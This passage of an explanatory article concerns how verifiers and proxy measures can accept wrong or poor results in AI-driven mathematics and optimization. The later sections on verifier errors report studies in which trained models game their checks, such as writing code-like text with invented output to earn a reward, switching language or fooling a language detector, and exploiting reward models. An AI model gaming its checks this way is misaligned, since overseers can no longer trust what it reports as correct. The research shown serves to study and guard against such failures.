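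The extra assumption therefore can't explain why the proof was easy. The explanation is that Aristotle proved the easier of two versions of the problem on Bloom's website. In both, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. The easier version allows the zeroth power, which is 1 for every base. The harder version excludes it, so the bases must have no common factor, or every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Aristotle's proof is a real result about the easier version, but it doesn't settle the harder one.

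### Valid proofs about the wrong game

When a formal statement describes a game or a machine, researchers can test it against the real thing. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned the rules of unfamiliar computer games by playing them, then wrote the rules in Lean and used them to prove what was possible.

The researchers built two levels of one game that a player can't win. Winning takes at least 19 units in the first and 36 in the second, but the player gets only 18 and 35. In all six runs, the system produced a valid Lean proof that its version of the level could not be won. But in two runs it proved a minimum that was too high, 20 instead of 19 in one and 47 instead of 36 in the other. In the first case, the system missed that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. In the second, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain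 had blocked it. After the researchers told it only that winning was possible with fewer units than it had proved necessary, the system found both mistakes by playing further and proved corrected bounds.

In another run, the system proved the correct minimum, 19, but its proof didn't hold for the actual game. The learned rules left out a refund and let the block collect fuel where the game does not.

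Pan and colleagues also inserted errors on purpose to see which ones their checks would detect. The checks combined Lean with a separate audit of the theorem statements:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean versions | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous statement | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | 0 of 18 |
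| Wrong goal or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 |

The audit, not Lean's kernel, caught the six vacuous statements. It checked whether anything could satisfy a theorem's assumptions, which requires no knowledge of the game. But a wrong rule can be consistent, so finding one requires comparing it with what happens in the game.

A proof can at least narrow down where to look for an error. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a model with one wrong rule and asked it to find a move whose outcome the model got wrong. On the first level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules that the proof relied on, and in 29 of 42 with one. On the second level, the list raised its successes only from 1 of 21 to 3 of 21.

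### Reading the Poincaré disproof

In December 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches them point by point. They are smoothly equivalent if such a map and its inverse are both smooth, meaning they can be differentiated any number of times. The conjecture is that every smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, refutes the conjecture.

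The Lean files contain 327,902 lines, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). The statement of the conjecture is a few lines long. In words, it states that every smooth, Hausdorff n-dimensional manifold that is homotopy equivalent to the n-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to that sphere. The theorem states that this is false for n = 4.

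A reader has to check what each of these terms contributes:

- **Manifold.** Every small region of M must look like ordinary n-dimensional space, with smooth changes between overlapping coordinate systems.
- **Hausdorff.** Any two points must have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Without this condition there would be an easy counterexample: a sphere with a second copy of one patch, joined to the original along only half of the patch.
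- **Homotopy equivalent.** One can turn M into the sphere by a kind of continuous deformation that may also squash parts together. This is a looser requirement than having the same topology, but in four dimensions the two agree for spheres. The counterexample in the proof meets the stricter one.
- **Smoothly equivalent.** The conjecture must require that some smooth equivalence exists, so that its negation rules out all of them.

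GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the last point with the function y = x³. It matches the number line with itself, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at 0. This doesn't make the line exotic, because y = x matches it with itself smoothly in both directions. A statement that one particular map fails to be smooth would therefore be far too weak.

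The statement doesn't require M to be compact, which roughly means finite in extent and without missing edges. This omission is harmless because any four-dimensional Hausdorff manifold that is homotopy equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is compact.

OpenAI adapted the statement from one in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, so a reader can compare the two. Go Check Yourself lists the definitions inside the proof, such as the construction of the exotic sphere, as still needing inspection. These definitions are worth studying to understand the argument, but they can't change what the theorem says, because the final statement doesn't mention them. Even if one of them described the wrong object, the proof could succeed only if that object refuted the conjecture.

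GeekRadar cites a public report that Lean accepted the proof with only the three standard axioms. The theorem establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists. The six accompanying papers go further. For instance, they claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover.

The Lean proof also covers only one of OpenAI's two arguments, the one that counts solutions, called monopoles, of certain equations. The other argument uses Khovanov homology, which assigns algebraic objects to knots and links, and a tool that Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that this argument has no Lean proof yet, and has started a public project to write one. The first argument is enough to show that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't show that the second argument is correct.

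### How far public statements can be repaired

Proponents of formal mathematics can reply that formal statements are public, reusable and much shorter than proofs. If someone finds an error in a statement, correcting it once helps everyone who uses it afterward.

The *Formal Conjectures* collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and its contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not say what was meant. In 48 percent of those cases, the original problem was worded accurately and explicitly, but the formal statement misrepresented it. Some fixes also improved the original wording. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the question needed several conditions that nobody had written down.

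Contributors also test new definitions by proving small theorems about them, such as known cases. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same safeguard when they had a language model translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, their system had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. These tests catch many mistakes, but a wrong definition can still agree with the right one on those terms.

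Existing formal statements are especially useful when someone announces a major result. The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure, which would let mathematicians use complex coordinates consistently across it. After someone announced that it can, a formal proof of a statement already in the collection confirmed the result. The statement used to formally check the Jacobian counterexample had also come from that collection.

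But someone has to find an error before it can be repaired. Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, yet a later audit of 100 statements from a fixed test set found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Four were impossible to prove, three weakened the intended claim, and seven changed the meaning slightly but were at least as hard as the originals.

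Automatic provers help expose errors, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof prompts people to reread the statement. They are less likely to expose errors like the last seven, since a proof of such a statement would look as difficult as expected. Language models can compare a statement with its source, but they raise many false alarms. In the tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the most accurate model found 87 percent of the labeled errors, but only 30 percent of its warnings were correct.

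Repairs don't reach every copy, either. To keep scores comparable, *Formal Conjectures* never changes a published test set and corrects errors only in the next version. For miniF2F, Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants with different corrections, and papers often don't specify which one was used.

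## Exact measures that miss what designers valued

In the cases so far, the formal statement differed from the intended one, and someone who knew the intended problem could find the mistake by rereading. A specification can also be inadequate without such a mistake. The designers wrote down the quantity they meant, the verifier computes it exactly and the result is true, but the quantity is only a proxy, something measurable that people optimize in place of what they value.

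AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers is one instruction shorter than the best human program. But people want a sorting program that finishes quickly, and someone has to run this one to find out whether it does, because rereading the specification won't settle that.

### Short programs and fast programs

Mankowitz and colleagues call a program's length "only a proxy" for its performance. To test it, they generated correct sorting programs of various lengths, timed them and calculated the correlation between length and running time. A correlation near 1 means that longer programs reliably take longer to run, and a negative correlation means that longer programs tend to run faster.

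For programs that sort exactly three, four, five, six or seven numbers, the correlation was at least 0.98. For programs that sort up to three numbers, it was 0.65. For up to four it was −0.02, and for up to five it was −0.68, so in that last group the shorter programs tended to be slower.

The two groups differ because of branching. A program for exactly five numbers runs all its instructions in order, whatever the input. A program for up to five must check how many there are and jump to the right part. The instructions it jumps over add to its length but not to its running time. Jumps can also slow a program in a way its length doesn't reflect. A processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, so at a branch it has to predict which way the program will go, and a wrong prediction wastes that work.

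Even without branches, instructions differ in speed. Multiplication usually takes longer than addition, and a processor can execute several instructions at once if none needs another's result. On a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran about 12 percent faster than a 13-instruction program written by a human. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the longer program replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

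For the tasks with branches, the researchers therefore also trained AlphaDev on measured running time, which produced programs 4 to 6 percent faster than the human ones. When they had rewarded length instead, its programs were 36 to 45 percent shorter, so savings in length are a poor guide to possible gains in speed.

Running time is closer to what people want, but it is harder to measure. Other activity on a machine can slow a program down, so each measurement used 10,000 random inputs. The researchers repeated the measurements on several machines and took the fifth percentile, assuming that most disturbances only make a program slower. Timing every candidate would have taken too long, so AlphaDev relied on a neural network's predictions and timed fewer than 0.002 percent of its programs. Correctness was still checked exactly, but speed was now estimated, and only for random inputs. Real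 lists are often partly sorted, which makes branches easier for the processor to predict.

### Seventy percent and 1.7 percent

When AlphaDev's programs went into the C++ library, Mankowitz and colleagues reported improvements of up to 70 percent for lists of five numbers and about 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000. A long sort repeatedly splits the list and calls these short programs only once the pieces are small. Splitting takes most of the time, and AlphaDev did not change that step.

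The supplement gives these changes in running time, where a minus sign means faster:

| Processor | 5 integers (32-bit) | 262,144 integers (32-bit) | 5 floating-point numbers | 262,144 floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −70.9% | −1.0% | −71.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | −61.0% | −1.7% | −59.2% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | −69.7% | no clear change | −78.6% | −0.8% |

For 32-bit integers, the 70 percent and 1.7 percent figures were measured on different processors. Sorting long lists of floating-point numbers, which can have decimal places, became slightly slower on the Intel processor.

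Shorter programs can't explain most of the gain on short lists. AlphaDev's program for four numbers is the same length as the best human one, yet the library's routine for four integers became 64 percent faster on the Intel processor. This suggests the library had not been using the best human program. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the swap move and partly to the absence of branches in the new code.

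### Rounding errors in fast matrix multiplication

The number of multiplications in a matrix method is also exact, but it leaves out additions and rounding errors. A computer normally stores about 16 digits of a number. Suppose it multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 10⁹) by itself. The top-left entry of the product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the standard method computes it correctly.

Strassen's method computes the same entry as p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆. Here p₅ is (1 + 10⁹)², or 1,000,000,002,000,000,001. That number has 19 digits, so the computer loses the final 1. The other terms are p₄ = −10⁹, p₂ = 10⁹ and p₆ = −10¹⁸, and the total comes to 0 instead of 1.

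Strassen's formula is still correct, but its proof assumes exact arithmetic. The top-left entry of the product does not depend on the entry 10⁹, but Strassen's method uses it in intermediate steps and relies on it canceling out, which it does only approximately after rounding.

The error of 1 is negligible beside the largest entry of the product, 10¹⁸. *Improving the Numerical Stability of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ballard, Benson and colleagues, 2015) explains that fast methods can guarantee accuracy only in this weaker sense. With the standard method, the error in each entry depends only on the row and column that produce it. Ballard and colleagues report that people avoid fast methods because of the weaker guarantee, even where they would save time, but argue that the loss of accuracy is not prohibitive in typical uses.

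### Two methods with 48 multiplications

The growth factor measures how much a method can magnify rounding errors. For Strassen's method, one multiplies the numbers of terms in the two factors of each product, then adds the results for the products used in each entry. The growth factor is the largest total. For example, p₅ = (a + d)(e + h) gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the four products in the top-left entry give 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for the standard method. If a method has coefficients other than 1 and −1, their sizes count too. Each time a method splits matrices into blocks, the error bound grows by roughly the growth factor.

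Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, compare their earlier method with a new one. Both use 48 multiplications, but the new method has a growth factor of 148 instead of 288, so its error bound after two rounds of splitting is about 3.8 times smaller.

The new method needs 284 additions and other simple operations, such as halving a number, in each round, while the earlier method needs 230. For large n×n matrices, the total number of operations is roughly c × n^2.79. The exponent is the same for both methods because it depends only on the 48 multiplications, but the constant c also depends on the simple operations. Each round replaces one multiplication with 48 multiplications of blocks that have a sixteenth as many entries, so the number of simple operations triples from one round to the next. Adding up all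 the rounds gives c = 1 + s/32, where s is the number of simple operations per round, so c is about 8.19 for the earlier method and 9.88 for the new one.

Dumas and colleagues also present a third version, with similar accuracy and a constant of only 7. It converts the matrices to another form at the start and converts the result back at the end, which leaves only six additions per round. The constant ignores the cost of converting, because its share of the work shrinks toward zero as the matrices grow. But it shrinks very slowly. Their formulas give these totals for 1,024×1,024 matrices if the methods keep splitting down to single numbers:

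| Method | Growth factor | Constant | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 2 (with exponent 3) | 2.15 billion |
| Earlier 48-multiplication method | 288 | 8.19 | 2.08 billion |
| New method | 148 | 9.88 | 2.51 billion |
| New method with conversion | similar accuracy to the new method | 7 | 2.48 billion |

At this size, the conversion takes more than four fifths of the last method's operations, and the new method takes more operations than the standard one. Real programs split only a few times and then use the standard method, so their totals differ.

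The growth factor is itself a proxy, because it limits the worst error and doesn't predict the typical one. It also depends on how one measures the size of a matrix. The figures above use the largest entry, which gives Strassen's method applied twice a growth factor of 12², or 144, slightly better than 148. If size is instead the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the new method has the lowest error bound of those compared. In tests on random matrices, the new method and the version with conversion were almost always the most accurate, so the second measure predicted accuracy better in those tests.

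### Rewarding speed on a particular chip

AlphaTensor's developers also tried rewarding speed directly. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), the system timed each correct method on either an Nvidia V100 GPU or a Google TPU and added a bonus for speed. The timed task was multiplying two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each split into 16 blocks.

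The methods it found ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice, though they use as many multiplications and more additions. The compiler could merge their additions into larger operations more easily, so counting additions would have been misleading too. The methods were also faster on matrices larger than those used in training. But a method tuned for one chip did less well on the other, and the reward did not account for rounding errors or energy use.

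### Packing bins that nobody has seen yet

FunSearch produced rules for packing items into bins of fixed capacity. Items arrive one at a time, and a rule has to place each one without knowing what comes next. The score depends on how many bins the rule uses. FunSearch evolved one rule on 20 lists of 120 items, with random sizes from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. A program can count the bins used for those lists exactly, but users want a rule that works on future lists.

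*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains what this rule does. The usual rule, best-fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rule puts the item into a bin that would have at most 7 units left, if there is one. Otherwise it uses a bin that would have more than 21 units left, and if there is none, it opens a new bin.

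Suppose the only open bin has 60 units free and an item of size 45 arrives. Best-fit puts the item in that bin and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest size is 20. FunSearch's rule opens a new bin and keeps the 60 units for a better match, such as an item of size 58. This saves bins only if enough items follow. On lists of 500 items, the rule used about 2 percent fewer bins than best-fit, but on lists of fewer than 90 items it used more on average.

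How well the rule performs also depends on the kind of list. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested it on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets, and best-fit came first overall, with FunSearch's rule second. Another FunSearch rule, evolved on sizes from a different distribution, had the highest average number of excess bins on every dataset. The training scores were a reasonable guide to performance on new lists of the same kind, where FunSearch's rules had beaten best-fit, but not on lists in general.

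Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds. On 500-item lists with the original range of sizes, it used 0.71 percent fewer bins than FunSearch's rule. They had to tune the thresholds for each kind of list, and they concede that knowing that best-fit could be beaten may have helped them.

They also found no earlier research on the size distributions that FunSearch's developers had chosen. They think this is most likely because nobody considered these cases important. If so, FunSearch did improve on every published rule in these cases, but the test was not demanding.

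### Which open problems are worth solving

A mathematical problem can be open because it is hard or because few people have tried it. The number of open problems a model solves is therefore a weak proxy for its contribution to mathematics, even if every proof is correct. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that Erdős's problems vary widely in difficulty and significance.

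Thomas Bloom, who catalogued these problems, has criticized using the whole list as a benchmark for AI. In his paper with Adamczewski on FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom judges that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure. He says mathematicians had forgotten them until his website popularized them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Bloom names problem 90 (the unit distance conjecture), problem 146 and problem 183 as clear exceptions. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them. Bloom calls AI's solution of them a watershed.

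The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of real numbers can both grow.

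Those later results are evidence that the method was valuable. A less famous problem can also lead to a useful method. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof that used an approach no human had thought of. Experts believe the approach may have further uses.

Bloom calls the choice of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős "very personal and subjective". The prizes Erdős offered would have been a more objective criterion, but Bloom included many problems without a prize and left out some with large ones. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that some of the 68 may have surprisingly simple solutions, so even a careful choice doesn't guarantee that a solution will contain important ideas. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and a single insight might settle all seven, though Bloom would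 find that surprising. A count of solved problems could therefore overstate the number of new ideas.

### When another measure helps

Adding a measure helps most when it reveals a candidate that is better in one respect and no worse in the others. The usual way of multiplying two complex numbers takes four multiplications of real numbers. A method often attributed to Gauss takes three but can magnify rounding errors more. *Numerical Stability and Tensor Nuclear Norm* (Dai and Lim, 2022) presents a method that also takes three and has the same growth factor as the usual one. In their tests on complex matrices, it was nearly as fast as Gauss's method and nearly as accurate as the usual one. Someone who counted only multiplications would have had no reason to look for it, because Gauss's method already takes three.

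The measures often conflict. A variant of Strassen's method by Shmuel Winograd needs 15 additions instead of 18, but its growth factor is 18 instead of 12, and Dai and Lim's experiments confirm that it is less accurate. Someone who calculates with exact fractions can choose Winograd's variant because there are no rounding errors, but someone who works with 16 digits may prefer Strassen's original. If an optimizer needs a single score, its designers have to decide how much accuracy to give up to save an addition. If they choose badly, the score can favor the wrong method, even if both measures are exact.

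The gap is smallest when designers can test candidates under the conditions of real use, such as on the user's own machine and data. This is often too slow to do during a search, or the data don't exist yet. It may take years to learn how valuable a mathematical method is, because its value depends on what others manage to do with it.

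## How rare wrong acceptances come to dominate under search

Sorting programs and matrix methods have exact checks, even if those checks leave out something people value. The verifiers for most ordinary programs and written answers sometimes accept wrong ones. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is much worse than zero on hard problems, where right candidates are rare and searches are long.

### How many accepted candidates are right

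Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Of all candidates, a share pt is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted. The chance that an accepted candidate is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a verifier accepts every right candidate (t = 1) and 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. If it checks a million candidates, the results depend on p:

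| Share of right candidates (p) | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 100 | 1% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but right candidates become scarcer while the number of wrong acceptances hardly changes. If f were 0, every accepted candidate would be right in all four rows, but halving f would raise the last figure only from 1 to 2 percent. With any f above 0, most acceptances are wrong if solutions are rare enough.

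Wrong rejections only lengthen the search. With f = 0 and t = 1/2, the search needs about twice as many candidates. Based on a simplified model of AI discovery, *NOVA* (2026) recommends using more computing power to check each candidate as new valid results become rarer.

A second verifier can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. *Odds Law* (2026) shows this using the odds, the ratio of right to wrong candidates, which each independent verifier multiplies by t/f. In the last row of the table, the odds after one check are about 1 to 100. A second, equally good independent verifier would multiply them by 10,000, to about 100 to 1, so about 99 percent of the candidates that passed both would be right.

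Real verifiers, however, often make the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half the answers are right, and voting raises the acceptance of right answers from 80 to 90 percent but that of wrong answers from 20 to 30 percent. The share then falls from 80 to 75 percent. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a decline on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

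### Trying again until the verifier accepts

If 100,000 independent wrong candidates each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance, the verifier will accept ten of them on average. The chance that it rejects them all is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The simplest search, called resampling, draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. Iyengar derives the chance that this produces a right answer within N attempts:

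(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a single candidate. The first factor is the formula from above, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For p = 1 in a million and t = 1, the chance of ending with a right answer is:

| Attempts | f = 1 in 10,000 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.63% | 1% |
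| 100,000 | 0.99% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99% | 99.995% |

With 1,000 attempts, the two verifiers do about equally well, so a small trial would not reveal the difference. As attempts increase, the exact verifier approaches certainty while the other stays at 1 percent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same limit for unlimited resampling.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on two collections of short Python tasks. Language models wrote at least 200 programs per task for one collection and 50 for the other. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this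 mistake because they contained only whole numbers.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study.

Later acceptances are also less reliable than earlier ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe the results of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using two kinds of task. Its programs are right 87 percent of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the total, but only 13 percent of the time on hard ones. If the verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of wrong ones (t = 1 and f = 0.25), 96 percent of accepted programs are right on easy tasks but only 37 percent on hard ones. The verifier usually accepts a program for an easy task on the first attempt, so a task that is still unsolved after a few attempts is probably hard. These values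 imply that a program accepted on the first attempt is right 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent on the second and 42 percent on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if further attempts cost nothing.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted solutions and judged 28 percent incorrect on problems that needed two attempts, 35 percent on those that needed three or four, and 49 percent on those that needed five to eight. A language model that rechecked the solutions found at most about half as many errors.

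### Choosing the highest score

Some verifiers score each candidate, and the optimizer keeps the highest-scoring one. One such verifier is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a search relies heavily on a reward model's scores.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model as the "gold" standard because human judgments would have been too expensive. It trained smaller reward models on pairs of responses that the gold model had compared. It then drew n responses from a language model, kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, and scored that response with the gold model. As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising.

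The gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. Here, d measures how far the selection moves the responses away from the language model's usual ones, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the selected response is no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score.

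Random noise alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Choosing a high score then selects for favorable noise as well as quality, so the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the small model's score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had a different form or that some other effect was involved.

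More data increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by about 41 percent.

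### Why training tolerates random errors

Language models can still learn from verifiers that make many random mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers is right. According to the formula, only 0.4 percent of the rewarded answers are right. But each right answer is four times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one, so training raises p, the share of answers that are right. When p reaches 1/2, 80 percent of rewarded answers are right, and when it reaches 9/10, 97 percent are.

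In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model of training, wrong answers eventually die out if t is larger than f and take over if f is larger. The size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks confirmed that training switched from helping to harming where t equals f.

Speed still matters when training time is limited, and learning is very slow if right answers are rare. In the model of Rad and colleagues, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the share of right answers grows over 7,000 times more slowly when p is 1 in 1,000 than when it is 1 in 10. If p is 0, the share never grows. Training needs rewards to favour right answers only on average, while someone who wants to publish an accepted proof needs that particular acceptance to be correct.

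Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, simulated random errors by sometimes reversing the test results for a whole group of programs. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the average learning signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, weaker but in the same direction. At error rates up to 20 percent, one model's average score stayed within 0.01 of its error-free result of 0.890, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. At 40 percent, the score fell substantially. The researchers drew new errors each time the model saw a task, so the experiment did not cover errors that persist when a task is repeated.

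A wrong answer key is a persistent error, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on a mathematics test than one trained on correct answers. Some earlier studies had reported almost no difference, but at least 16 percent of the answers in one supposedly all-wrong key were correct, and Zhu and Kang removed these before training. Tolerance of wrong answers varies by model and subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models tolerated keys with up to 70 percent wrong answers in mathematics and science but did worse on graph problems when 50 percent were wrong.

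### Errors that an optimizer can learn to trigger

The calculations for resampling treat f as fixed, but f depends on which wrong candidates the optimizer proposes. It rises when an optimizer learns to repeat a mistake that the verifier always accepts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this kind of search as increasing evaluator error instead of averaging it out.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and predictable verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These sums can be checked exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the verifier and still measure true performance. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly just delayed learning.

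Predictable wrong acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of training, and progress stalled. When t and f are both 1, the formula gives p, so acceptance provides no information about whether an answer is right.

In other runs, the verifier accepted every response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and invent the output. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for the exact verifier.

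The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer covers fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, yet it led to worse results. A verifier that rejected every right answer written in English had an error rate close to 1 at first, but it only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to fool the language detector.

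Using the exact verifier at every tenth step rescued most of the stalled training, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it at every second step.

Models do not always learn to exploit a verifier's persistent errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and roughly half of the wrong acceptances in the main experiment were for programs with real bugs. But on new tasks, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the others, and wrong acceptances did not become more common during 400 steps of training.

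The untrained models had already produced the same kinds of wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for weak tests, possibly because these mistakes were specific to individual tasks, while a word such as "python" earned a reward on every task. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task to find weak tests, and the results predicted well which tasks would later produce wrong acceptances. Very rare errors are harder to find this way. If a verifier accepts wrong candidates at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 wrong candidates has a 37 percent chance of revealing no error. It takes about 30,000 wrong candidates to reduce that chance to 5 percent, and about three million if the rate is 1 in a million. Even then, the estimate applies only to candidates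 like those in the trial, and an optimizer may learn to propose different ones.

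## From complete verifiers to learned judges

A verifier's error rate can change when the optimizer proposes different candidates, but some verifiers are much more exposed to this than others. An exhaustive check covers every case, so it doesn't matter where the candidate came from. A language model used as a judge may fail on any answer unlike the ones its developers tried. The table orders common verifiers by how they can be wrong:

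| Verifier | What an acceptance establishes | How a wrong candidate can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check or certificate | The candidate meets the specification. | The checker or another part of the trusted base has a bug. |
| Randomized check | The candidate meets the specification, apart from a known small chance of error. | The random choices happen to miss the error, or the optimizer can predict them. |
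| Numerical check | A number is close to the right one, or a condition holds at certain points. | The number is a near miss, or the condition fails between the points. |
| Software tests | The output is right for the tested inputs. | The program fails on other inputs, or the agent got the output some other way. |
| Simulator or held-out data | The candidate works on a sample of cases. | Other cases are different. |
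| Human referees | Experts found no serious error. | They overlooked one. |
| Learned judge | A trained model rated the candidate as good. | The model mistakes some other feature for quality. |

This is not a ranking by error rate, since a careful referee may miss fewer errors than a weak set of tests.

### Checks with no error or a known one

An exhaustive check can still fail if there is an error in its trusted base, the code that must be correct for the check to be valid. For example, two Lean kernels accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, though an up-to-date second checker would have rejected it.

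A randomized check saves time but has a small chance of error. Suppose someone claims that the product of two n×n matrices A and B is C. Multiplying A and B again in the standard way takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes about 3n², or three million instead of a billion for n = 1,000. The verifier picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. If AB = C, they are always equal.

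Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
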